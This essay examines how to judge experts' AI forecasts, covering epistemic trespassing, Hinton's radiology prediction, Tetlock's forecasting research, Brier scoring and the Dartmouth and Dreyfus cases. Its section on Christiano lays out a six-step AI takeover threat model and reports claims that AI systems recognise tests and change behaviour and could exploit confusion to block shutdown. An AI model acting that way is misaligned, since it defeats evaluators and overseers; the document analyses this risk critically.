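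Less obvious cases involve what Ballantyne calls "hybridized questions", which need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Forecasting AI's effects nearly always involves such questions, so almost everyone who does it risks trespassing.

Trespassers could defend themselves by showing that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills work equally well in the other field. Ballantyne thinks they can rarely show any of these. He is particularly doubtful about skills, because psychologists have found that people often fail to apply what they know in unfamiliar settings. For example, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper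 at school.

People also apply familiar methods where they don't belong. Researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. Forecasters who have a good chart of AI test scores face a similar temptation to use it when someone asks them about unemployment.

Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions about other fields, but not to their investigating them. People can study the other field properly or limit their claims to their own. They can also make a conditional claim, such as "if hospitals adopt these systems, then...", or ask a colleague from the other field to check their answer.

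The main objection is that somebody has to decide which questions belong to which field. The economics writer Noah Smith complains in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne never explains who decides this, and that he ignores the benefits of working outside one's field. Both points matter for AI. No established discipline covers its future, and its researchers would have done well to listen to an early outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but also need to know whose views to take very seriously.

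Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question from being confident about the answer. This addresses part of Smith's complaint, because outsiders can still propose ideas. It is also easier to decide which field a question belongs to when the question is about a single step rather than a whole forecast. No single field covers what AI will do to medicine, but few people would dispute that hospital managers know how hospitals buy software.

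### Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns

Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and computer engineer who has worked on voice recognition, text recognition and electronic trading. Armstrong and colleagues accepted him as an AI expert. But in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he proposed a "Law of Accelerating Returns" that was supposed to explain the pace of biological evolution as well as of technology and computing. A more general version covered the history of the universe.

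Kurzweil is neither an evolutionary biologist nor a cosmologist. Armstrong and colleagues searched the literature and found nobody from either field who endorsed these laws, and the little academic work they found was mostly critical. They also noted that meteor impacts, changes in the sun or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions or billions of years, so the timing of evolution doesn't seem to follow a law. They concluded that Kurzweil was almost certainly wrong because he was "the non-expert here". His lack of training is a reason to look for better evidence, but the possibility of such delays is a much stronger argument against his claim.

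The law holds up much better if it covers only recent computing. Kurzweil knows this subject, and the trend has continued through several changes of technology. His forecasts of faster computers don't depend on the claims about evolution, so a biologist who refutes those claims hasn't refuted the forecasts. Kurzweil also predicted how people would use the computers. Those predictions relied on his own judgement about society, so the way to assess them is to check his track record.

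### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the kind of AI he had helped develop, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Few people knew more about image recognition. Four years earlier, he and two students had built a program that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

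But his advice also depended on several claims about medicine:

| What the forecast needs | Who knows about it |
|---|---|
| AI will get better than people at finding disease in images | AI researchers |
| It will work on the scanners and patients of ordinary hospitals | Radiologists and medical physicists |
| Regulators, insurers and courts will let it work without a doctor | Specialists in medical regulation and liability |
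| Radiologists do little besides reading images | Radiologists |
| Cheaper readings won't lead doctors to order many more scans | Health economists |

Hinton's expertise covered the first row. The fourth row was the most important hidden assumption, since radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry out procedures such as biopsies. A radiologist could have pointed this out in 2016 without knowing anything about neural networks. But she would have gone beyond her expertise if she had added that computers would never read scans as well as she did.

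Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The shortage shows that knowing how quickly a technology will improve isn't enough to predict when a profession will disappear. It doesn't show that radiologists' jobs are safe, because AI has improved a great deal since 2025.

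### Christiano's three-year forecast

Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

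He gave more precise figures at about the same time. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports his one-year figure. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a three-year figure of nearly 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. The three-year forecast is conditional, so someone who expects the companies to act could accept it and still be less worried.

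In an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows progress. If the 10% figure is based on the same assumption, he thinks there is about a 30% chance that such a system would take over within the year if it existed (0.10 ÷ 0.33). Much of his forecast therefore depends on what happens after somebody builds the system.

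A takeover of this kind needs roughly six steps:

| Step | Fields with relevant knowledge |
|---|---|
| Companies build AI that could overpower a government within three years | Machine learning, chip manufacturing, energy supply |
| Neither companies nor governments slow this down enough | Politics, business, international relations |
| Training gives the AI goals that its developers didn't intend | Alignment research |
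| Tests fail to reveal these goals in time | AI evaluation |
| The AI gains control of enough computers, money, weapons or human helpers | Computer security, robotics, military planning |
| Governments and the public fail to regain control | Political science, emergency management, history of coups |

Christiano is a leading expert on the third step. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he developed a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In the interview with Patel, he said that better grading of AI systems' work during training would help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent AI under control. He hoped AI systems would themselves find a solution.

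He also has relevant knowledge of how AI progresses and how to test it. In his lectures, he said that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would make the fourth step more likely. Other alignment researchers may disagree with him about any of this, but he has worked on these problems for years.

The last two steps are less familiar to Christiano. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his argument that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, citizens might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Christiano used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, so he has some experience of how officials work. But people who study coups, wars and disasters are better placed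 to judge how often confusion prevents a government from acting.

His argument about confusion may still be right, and readers can judge it without relying on his expertise. The same limits apply to his critics. A general who is sure that the armed forces could defeat a hostile AI may be a good source on the last step, but has no special knowledge of whether training will produce one. Nobody is an expert on all six steps, so anyone who is confident that the whole forecast is right or wrong must partly be trusting other people.

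### Who gains from a forecast, and who chooses to make one

Goldman compared choosing between experts to choosing between eyewitnesses. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and had good eyesight. Staff of AI companies are in some ways the best witnesses to AI progress, because they use systems the public hasn't seen. They probably also own shares in their employers, and those shares become more valuable when investors expect a lot from AI.

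Such interests can affect even sincere people. Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The company-funded studies weren't necessarily wrong, since companies may prefer to study drugs they already expect to do well. But a reader who saw only those studies would get too favourable an impression of the drugs.

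Staff at AI companies are still worth listening to, because outsiders often have no other source. It helps to separate what staff saw from what they concluded, and to ask for evidence that others can check. That was difficult with METR's report on Anthropic, which left out some of the most useful evidence at the company's request.

Christiano's interests could bias him in different directions, but they don't show whether his forecast is right. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he did little to promote OpenAI when he called on AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can prevent the theft of their models and research. He also runs an organisation that works on the danger he describes, and fear of that danger could help it attract money and staff.

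Selection also affects what experts in a field believe. People who fear AI are more likely to study its risks, and people who think it will achieve little are less likely to work at an AI company. If most researchers in a field held their view before they joined, their agreement is weak evidence for it, because they would probably agree whether or not it was true. The second bracket in Goldman's formula would then be close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues suspected that experts who choose to publish forecasts also differ from the rest of their field, but they had only one piece of data to support this.

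Selection can't explain every case. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks before he began warning the public about them, so fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn him to the subject. Even when fear leads people to a field, they may learn things that others don't know. Someone who became a seismologist after surviving an earthquake can still measure earthquakes accurately.

Critics of AI forecasts have interests too. A writer who has argued for years that AI is overrated would be embarrassed to change sides, and has readers who expect to hear the same view again. Goldman similarly noted that when expert witnesses regularly testify for the defence, their future work depends on how strongly they testify now.

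In Goldman's view, bias justifies trusting one expert over another if there is excellent evidence of it on one side, none on the other, and no other basis for choosing between them. Disputes about AI seldom meet these conditions. But for some steps in a forecast, the relevant experts have much less at stake. Someone who has managed the response to a large cyberattack knows a good deal about whether officials can act amid confusion, and their livelihood probably doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives.

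## When experience makes a forecaster reliable

Someone who has managed the response to a large cyberattack could still be bad at predicting how the next one will end, because knowing a subject and forecasting it are different skills. Some psychologists judge forecasters by whether their task lets them learn from experience, which requires that events follow patterns and that forecasters find out when they were wrong. Others, following the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, judge them by the accuracy of their earlier forecasts.

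### Shanteau's list of good and bad tasks

By the early 1990s, researchers who studied decisions had found experts biased, while those who studied thinking had found them better than novices at nearly everything. The psychologist Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that both groups were right about the people they had tested. The decision researchers had mostly tested people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the researchers who studied thinking had mostly tested people in stable fields such as physics.

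In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, summarised which professions Shanteau had put on each side. He found real skill among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. His table of the features that go with good and poor performance, which Armstrong and colleagues reprinted, reads roughly as follows:

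| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they examine stays the same | What they examine keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
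| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break the problem into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and colleagues placed forecasts of when AI will arrive firmly in the right-hand column, among tasks where experts tend to perform poorly. The only clear point in the forecasts' favour was that people expect some of them to be wrong.

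*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) examined weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation, which were highly accurate. The forecasters beat a model then in operational use and did about as well as a simple statistical formula. Accuracy varied much less between forecasters than between the two tasks, so the task was a better guide to the likely error than the forecaster's identity.

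Armstrong and colleagues concluded that performance depends mainly on the task. In Shanteau's own theory, the task was only one of five things that competence depends on. The others included knowledge of the subject and good decision strategies. Some features in his table may also be results of success. People build instruments and decision aids for problems they already partly understand, so the lack of such aids could be a sign that a field is young rather than a reason its experts fail.

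### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied people like fire commanders, whose intuition saves lives. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but after several years they found they agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition.

They treated intuition as recognition. In one study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

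This kind of skill requires an environment with reliable cues, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse can learn to tell when a baby is falling ill, because the baby shows signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. A share trader lacks reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. In a burning skyscraper with unusual structural damage, there are probably signs that the building will collapse, but a firefighter may never have had a chance to learn them.

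Forecasters can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, which made his intuition seem accurate.

Most professionals meet the two conditions in some parts of their work but not in others, which Kahneman and Klein called "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will sell its products, but not whether its shares are too cheap. Success at the first task makes such people more confident at the second, and neither they nor their clients can easily see where the skill ends. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to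 skill, since an unfounded hunch can feel the same as one based on long practice.

### The conditions applied to four AI forecasts

| Forecast | Is there a regular pattern? | How soon does the forecaster learn the result? | How far to trust an expert's hunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's score on a benchmark | Often, though new methods cause jumps and scores can't pass 100% | Within a year, on many benchmarks | A good deal |
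| The length of task AI can finish | A trend over several years, which may bend | Every few months for the near future | Some for next year, much less for 2030 |
| The arrival of AGI | There is no earlier case | Once, possibly with a dispute over whether it has happened | Little |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | There is no earlier case | Never, if the answer is yes | Hardly at all |

The first two rows have changed since 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues wrote that AI forecasters could expect little feedback of any kind. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores can now learn of dozens of errors a year. But this feedback may mislead, as the physician's did. If companies train their models to do well on popular tests, a forecaster can predict the scores correctly for years and mistake what is mostly knowledge of how hard companies work on tests for knowledge of how capable AI is.

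A researcher who uses new models every day may develop a good sense of whether next year's models will be able to finish a programming job that takes a skilled person two days. That sense is less reliable for projects that would take a person months, because they involve other people, changing instructions and goals that are hard to check. Few people have watched an AI system attempt many projects of that length.

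An expert on the questions in the first two rows can easily sound like an expert on those in the other two. A researcher who has been right about benchmarks for five years has earned some trust as a benchmark forecaster, but forecasting AGI is a different task. Forecasting extinction differs even more, because the outcome also depends on politics, military power and luck.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and a forecast can also rest on explicit argument. If someone argues from stated premises that the risk of extinction is high, other people can examine the reasons, and the forecaster's lack of practice with extinctions doesn't refute them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions still apply to any intuitive judgements the argument depends on. Carlsmith wrote out his premises carefully but still had to choose a probability for each, and he couldn't have learned from experience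 whether 40% was too high for the step from disaster to disempowerment.

### Grind and insight

Some goals need only hard work and resources. Armstrong and colleagues called this "grind" and contrasted it with "insight", where progress has to wait for a new idea. They thought people can usually predict grind quite well. For example, project managers who aren't directly involved in a project are often good at estimating how long it will take. Moore's law was their best example, because the work of many engineers averages out to a fairly steady curve.

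Forecasters who derive the date of AI from the growth of computing power usually assume that steady work will be enough. Others think that AI needs new ideas, and Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone could predict when those ideas will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been unproven since 1859. If building AI was as hard as proving it, they wrote, forecasts of AI's date would need much wider margins of error.

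On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof the next day.

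Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as early as 2026. The journalist Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

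These errors support what Armstrong and colleagues said about forecasting. They chose the hypothesis as an example of something nobody could date, and twelve years later forecasts from both the experts and the crowd were still off by nine years or more. A single case can't show that all insights are equally hard to date.

The proof also seems to have needed new ideas, not just a lot of routine calculation. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he had been trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them "new and shocking". He guided the work to a similar situation in the full problem, and Claude then made a series of suggestions that left him in awe.

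The claim that effort can't produce insight is now doubtful. Companies improve their models partly by adding computing power, which is grind, and the models then produce mathematical ideas. If an AI system can try thousands of approaches and a computer can reject the bad ones, spending money on chips becomes a fairly dependable way to get new ideas. Armstrong and colleagues had already said that grind and insight differ in degree. The proof doesn't show how far this goes, because a mathematician who knew the field chose the direction. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check the answer, whereas nobody has a similar check for a plan to make a superintelligent AI safe.

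Signs also appeared in the months before the proof. In August an internal version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a bound on a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, but that wasn't a forecast of when one would come. By October AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). That month, Williams reports, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once.

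An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, forecasters may be able to predict how many famous problems AI will solve in a year, even if they can't predict which. This would help them forecast AGI if it depends on many small discoveries, since some delays and lucky breaks would cancel out. If AGI depends on a single missing idea, we can learn little from the proof in November about when someone, or some AI system, will find it.

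### Why a formula can beat the expert it imitates

Armstrong and colleagues recommended that experts who do badly at a task design a simple model and use it to make the forecasts. This sounds odd because the model contains only part of what the expert knows.

The best-known demonstration is a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe. Goldberg had 29 clinicians read the personality test results of 861 patients and judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Each patient also had an independent diagnosis. For each clinician, Goldberg calculated how much weight that person seemed to give to each of the test's 11 scales, and turned the weights into a formula. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

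A formula can predict better than a person because it treats the same case the same way every time, while people often judge it differently on different days. Suppose a clinician's own rule would have a correlation of 0.6 with the true diagnosis if she always followed it, but she gets tired and distracted, so her judgements have a correlation of only 0.8 with her rule. If her lapses are random, the correlation between her judgements and the truth is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.6 for a formula that always applies her rule.

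A review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, found that mechanical methods beat human judges in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the humans did better in eight. Kahneman and Klein explained this by the kinds of task involved and didn't take it as proof that people are incompetent. Formulas do best where the cues are weak, because statistics can detect a faint pattern and a formula will use it every time. People with enough practice would find strong, simple cues themselves. Formulas also do better at very predictable tasks, where people fail only because their attention wanders.

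Loan decisions suit a formula because banks have records of many similar borrowers and know who repaid. Kahneman and Klein listed further requirements, including confidence that the formula contains the right variables and that changing conditions won't soon make it useless. A model of benchmark scores may meet these requirements for a year or two. A model of when AGI will arrive doesn't, since there are no past arrivals to fit it to and its inputs are expert judgements. It will combine those judgements consistently, but that doesn't correct any errors in them. The AI Futures Project, for instance, has said that its model did not predict how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

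So the clinical studies are weak evidence that a model will give a better date for AGI than its builder's own judgment would. A better reason to want a model is that other people can check each of its assumptions. Aghion and Bunel could show exactly which of Acemoglu's numbers they rejected, which they couldn't have done if he had only said that AI would have a small effect on productivity.

### Tetlock's political experts

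Klein's field usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues. Larrick and Feiler require more than a good reputation. Their definition in *Expertise in Decision Making* includes superior performance that the expert can repeat. Tetlock tested political experts by that standard in a project lasting almost 20 years.

Philip Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. The blogger Jason Collins, in his post *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or in between. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, but they barely did better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance. Those with more years of experience were no more accurate.

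Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were terrible, although people often quote Tetlock's findings to show that expertise is worthless. Kahneman and Klein's less flattering summary is that the experts did no better at long-term forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Both can be true if basic knowledge of current affairs is what helps, since regular newspaper readers have it and many students lack it. Studying politics beyond that level seemed to add little.

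The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between the hedgehog, who knows one big thing, and the fox, who knows many things. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the foxes as people who often used words like "however", and reports that they had modest but real foresight. Armstrong and colleagues drew on this work when they counted a lack of theoretical rigidity in an expert's favour. A reader can check for this flexibility without understanding the subject, but it is only a rough sign, since an AI researcher can use words like "however" and still forecast badly.

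Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project produced the superforecasters. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, luck alone would not explain their lasting success. The best forecasters scored higher than other participants on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, spent longer on each question and updated their answers more. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. A statistical model of these factors correlated at 0.64 with people's scores, so it accounted for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in them. Political knowledge was one of the factors, so the superforecasters' success doesn't show that forecasters can do without knowledge of the subject.

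### Scoring two forecasters

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) across questions. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In this invented example, Nadia is a cautious forecaster and Tom is a bold one.

| Question | Outcome | Nadia's forecast | Nadia's score | Tom's forecast | Tom's score |
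|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI model pass a set benchmark score this year? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Will a certain company release a model by June? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will a certain country ban chatbots? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Will AI prove a certain theorem? | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.165** | | **0.226** |

Tom was closer on three of the four questions, but Nadia has the better score because he was nearly certain about the one he got wrong. If AI had failed to prove the theorem, his average would have been 0.001 and hers 0.065. One surprising event can reverse a ranking based on four questions, so a track record means little until it covers many questions that don't all depend on the same event.

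The score is least useful for the largest risks. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If humanity survives, they will score 0.0001 and 0.04. The first person's score is much better, but it is only weak evidence for their forecast because both people thought survival was likely. Someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts should end up only 55% confident in the lower one (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.80)), and only after waiting until 2100.

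### Does short-range skill carry over?

Superforecasters earned that label mostly by forecasting short-range questions well. Kahneman and Klein thought nobody could forecast politics over the long term. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. If the future depends on accidents like this, even a perfect record on next year's elections is little evidence that someone's forecast for 2100 is reliable.

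Tetlock replies that some subjects stay predictable for longer than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders, so long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless.

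This is some of the best evidence on long-range forecasts, but it is only partly reassuring about forecasts of AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists know which countries have the materials and the motive. AI has changed much faster, and AGI would be the first of its kind.

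Older technology forecasts don't provide the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy found that many long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and that others can't be checked because the necessary information is secret or no longer collected. Few forecasts about AI are both old enough and precise enough to score. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the long-range answers from one tournament to opinion polls, which record what people believe but don't predict much.

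Supporters of scoring accept that there is too little data and want to start collecting it. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*, which recommends Tetlock's book on political experts, advises people to write down numerical probabilities and score them, even if this takes decades. The advice is sensible for an institution that will still exist in 2050, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide about AI next year. Splitting a distant question into nearer ones could produce results sooner, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with extinction, few of the nearer questions made much difference to what people believed about the distant one.

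### Could a generalist see the trend break?

Good generalist forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, which works badly when the causes have changed. In an interview with superforecaster Dan Mayland, the Forecasting Research Institute discussed when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem and noted that only one of the seven had been solved. One solution in the 25 years since the prizes began suggests a rate of about 4% a year. A forecaster who used that rate for 2026 would have failed to account for how AI was changing mathematics.

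Specialists had at most a small advantage in this case, even though they understand the causes. Murphy and colleagues reported that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2040. Tao's guess for the Riemann hypothesis was later than the crowd's. Only the people doing the work could see the break coming. Alpöge says he and Claude reached the more general result on 16 November, four days before the public heard of it.

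It is also unclear whether superforecasters are generally more accurate than specialists. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found strong evidence that top forecasters are more accurate than the public and simple models, but surprisingly little that they are more accurate than domain experts. The belief that they are comes largely from a claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. That figure compares the two groups' pooled forecasts, and part of the gap may come from how each group's forecasts were combined. The analysts may also have been answering questions outside their specialities. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, has since confirmed that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

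Warren Hatch, who replied to the review on the company's behalf, thought the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together. On the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, a specialist could explain how long it takes to enrich enough uranium, and a superforecaster could point out how many countries have started weapons programmes and given them up. For AGI, a specialist can describe what the models do now, but a superforecaster has no earlier cases to consult.

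## How experts, outsiders and skilled forecasters have done on AI

People have been forecasting AI for more than seventy years, long enough to check some of their predictions. If training, relevant experience or forecasting skill helps identify whom to believe, people who had it should have predicted more accurately than people who didn't. The early record counts against training, because a philosopher with no background in AI described the field's first decades better than its founders did.

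### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer studying "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought a well-chosen team could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in one summer.

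Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the proposal using only what people knew in 1955, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious. On that basis, the proposal looked very good. Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer, the 701. Some of the four had built working machines, so they had direct feedback about what computers could do. The four had also divided the problem into parts, which Shanteau associated with good expert performance. They knew that a machine couldn't check every possibility and that everyday language differs from formal language.

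Their confidence seems to have depended on a hidden assumption that they could handle language as they had often handled other complicated problems, by building a simple model and then improving it. Computers could already do calculations that had once required very skilled people, so there was little reason to think that understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, would be harder. Researchers later found that it was much harder. Tasks that people find easy are often the most difficult for machines, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox.

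A careful reader in 1955 could have doubted the plan. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thinking. The early successes might also have come from the easiest problems. But Armstrong and colleagues thought these doubts justified more modest wording, not rejecting the plan.

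They concluded that the forecast was very wrong and that nobody had fully accomplished any of the tasks by 2014. This is a little harsh, because the text promised only an advance on one or more problems. The promise was so vague that the organisers could have called almost any result a success.

### Dreyfus's critique

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and AI" for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The paper compared AI researchers to alchemists. Armstrong and colleagues found nothing in Dreyfus's background to suggest that he knew about AI or even specialised in theories of the mind. He contradicted and ridiculed experts in their own field, which is close to a textbook case of what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing.

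He was right about a great deal. He noticed that AI projects tended to start with a success that led to grand claims, then run into unexpected difficulties and end in disappointment. From this he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and that good chess programs were still a long way off. He expected trouble because human language is full of ambiguity that people resolve from context, and because people recognise objects largely through unconscious processes that they can't describe to a programmer. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed that his reasons were right as well as his conclusions.

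Dreyfus's mistake was to infer a limit on all computers from the difficulties of existing programs. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". He also distrusted heuristics, the rules of thumb that let a program search without checking everything. He later denied claiming that AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues relied on the 1965 text because people often remember their failed predictions as better than they were.

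There were some signs in 1965 that Hubert Dreyfus deserved a hearing. He knew the research well, and many of his claims were testable. Collins and Evans might have credited him with interactional expertise. But plenty of well-read outsiders are wrong, and Armstrong and colleagues didn't think these signs were strong enough to justify believing him over the experts. They thought AI researchers should have treated his analysis as possibly correct and watched whether the cycle he described continued. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, thought researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's comments much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

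### Whose forecast looks better now

Armstrong and colleagues could already cite computers that beat everyone at chess, translated most texts understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Digital computers were not near their limit, and they have since gone much further without any need for non-digital machines. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

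The Dartmouth goals look much more reasonable now than they did in 2014, because machines can use language and solve problems that only people could solve in 1955. The organisers expected to reach those goals by describing intelligence precisely, but today's systems learned from examples, and nobody has written down a precise description of how people understand a sentence. Dreyfus was right to doubt that researchers could turn everything people do unconsciously into explicit rules, but he did not foresee that a computer might do those things without being given the rules.

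So who forecast better depends on the question. An official deciding in 1965 what to fund for the next ten years should have listened to Dreyfus. Someone who wanted to know whether digital computers could ever do these things would have got a better answer from the Dartmouth researchers. Before 2014, it was easy to conclude that Dreyfus had been right on both questions.

Two cases can't show whether outsiders generally do better. Armstrong and colleagues chose famous predictions, and people remember Dreyfus partly because he was right about so much. A philosopher who wrote an equally confident paper in 1965 and got everything wrong would be much harder to find.

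### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

A forecaster who makes many predictions is easier to assess. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil described what the world would be like in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided his description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order and judged at least ten, and one judged all 172. Kurzweil had plainly chosen 2009 because it was a round ten years ahead, so a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

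| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

By this count, 42% of the judgements were favourable, or 48% excluding the unclassifiable ones. One person supplied nearly a third of the 531 judgements, but giving every volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A separate group on a volunteering website rated 57% of the statements false or weakly false, compared with 46% in the first group. Armstrong and colleagues gave that result less weight because nobody had randomised the order of the statements or hidden who made them.

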